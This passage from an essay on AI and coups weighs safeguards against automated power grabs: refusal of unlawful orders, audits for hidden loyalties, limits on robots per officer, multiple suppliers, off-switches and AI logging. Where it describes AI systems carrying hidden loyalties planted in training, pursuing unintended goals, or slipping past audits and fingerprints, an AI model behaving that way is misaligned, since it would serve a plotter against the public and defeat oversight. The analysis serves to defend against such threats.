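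Weber also describes a dilemma for China's leaders. If they leave people in charge of security, human error may bring down the government, but if they hand control to AI, it may follow goals nobody intended, in ways nobody understands. Better information could even make the leaders less popular. They have long let the public blame local officials, but people may blame Beijing once everyone knows it can see what happens in every town.

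Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also reject the common assumption that AI favors autocracies because they face less oversight. But the argument about concentrated power doesn't depend on autocracies gaining more than democracies, because a democracy with a large automated army could be in danger from its own leaders.

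A ruler who could crush any protest might still need people to work for him. A commenter on the online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that no practical number of robots could protect mines and factories from a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone, so the commenter thinks rulers will still need people to accept their government as legitimate. The essay suggests that popularity may matter less once automated industry, rather than taxes on workers, pays for weapons.

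This disagreement is largely about how much a ruler gains from the people he rules. In the earlier example about emigration, the ruler gained 150 a year from a resident who brought in 300 and cost 150. If machines take over most of the resident's work and he brings in only 100, the ruler loses 50 a year on him. Davidson and his coauthors compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they don't need to tax their citizens. The objection about legitimacy is therefore much weaker if the rest of the economy is automated before police and armies than if police and armies are automated first.

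### Safeguards and how they could fail

The most direct safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. If this worked, it would restore refusal based on an order's content, which has protected people in the past. According to Forethought, designers currently build military AI only to follow instructions and leave legal judgments to its users.

But the law is often unclear in a political crisis. Judge Lin found that Anthropic hadn't received the notice it was owed, while the appeals court found that it had. If judges with months to study similar facts can disagree, a robot outside a parliament may not be able to tell which side is acting lawfully. A leader could also use AI to write convincing legal justifications, or divide an unlawful plan into steps that each look harmless. Some of the most dangerous steps, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal.

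Auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties. Davidson and his coauthors want outside auditors to have access to the model's inner workings, training data and training code. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal any later tampering but not a loyalty planted during training.

Suppose an audit finds a hidden loyalty 70 percent of the time. Three independent audits would all miss it only 2.7 percent of the time, but if they relied on the same flawed tool, they could all miss it 30 percent of the time. The tool might be an AI system from the company under investigation. Auditors are most likely to use such a tool if one company is far ahead of the others, which is also when a hidden loyalty would be most dangerous.

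Staffing rules would keep people in positions where they can refuse orders. Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. Tokson proposes that police robots should never use deadly force to defend themselves, and that a human operator should normally direct any deadly force they use to protect others.

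Another rule would limit how many armed machines one officer can command. If a coup takes 1,000 robots and no officer may command more than 50, a plotter needs 20 officers.

| Limit per officer | Officers needed | Chance that all agree, if each is 50% likely to | Chance that all agree, if each is 95% likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0001% | 36% |

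The limit works very well if the officers decide independently and the plotter can't choose them, but much less well if he has filled the posts with loyal people, as the last column shows. Finding 20 loyal officers is easier than finding a thousand loyal soldiers. An operator's approval can also become a formality, as it could with Israel's Lavender system.

These rules are also easy to withdraw. According to Forethought, the main US limits on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive that the government could cancel at any time. In a war, the government would be under pressure to relax or drop any rule that slowed the army down.

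Dividing control would make it harder for one person to misuse the machines. A government could require several officials to approve large operations, let a court veto them, and buy its weapons from several companies. Adding suppliers reduces the risk only if a plotter needs all of them. In the example of five suppliers, the government had a 67 percent chance of finding at least one that would cooperate, but a plotter who needed all five would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting their cooperation. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, or a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI could affect all their weapons.

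Davidson and his coauthors also propose an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgment. The switch could stop a coup by machines, but whoever controlled it could also disarm the forces defending the government. It would need several keyholders who could act quickly.

Automation could make some abuses easier to discover, because AI systems can record everything they do. Forethought wants the United States to keep logs of all government use of AI as federal records and to automatically report suspicious activity to courts or congressional committees. This would help only if those bodies could see classified work and were willing to act on what they found.

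A leader who was already powerful could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his coauthors accept this, but think many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. That is plausible for an official who is merely tempted, but less so for one who has planned a coup for years. Safeguards would also have to be in place before machines can replace soldiers, while soldiers and officials can still refuse to help remove the safeguards. In the United States, Congress could add such safeguards to its annual defense bill.
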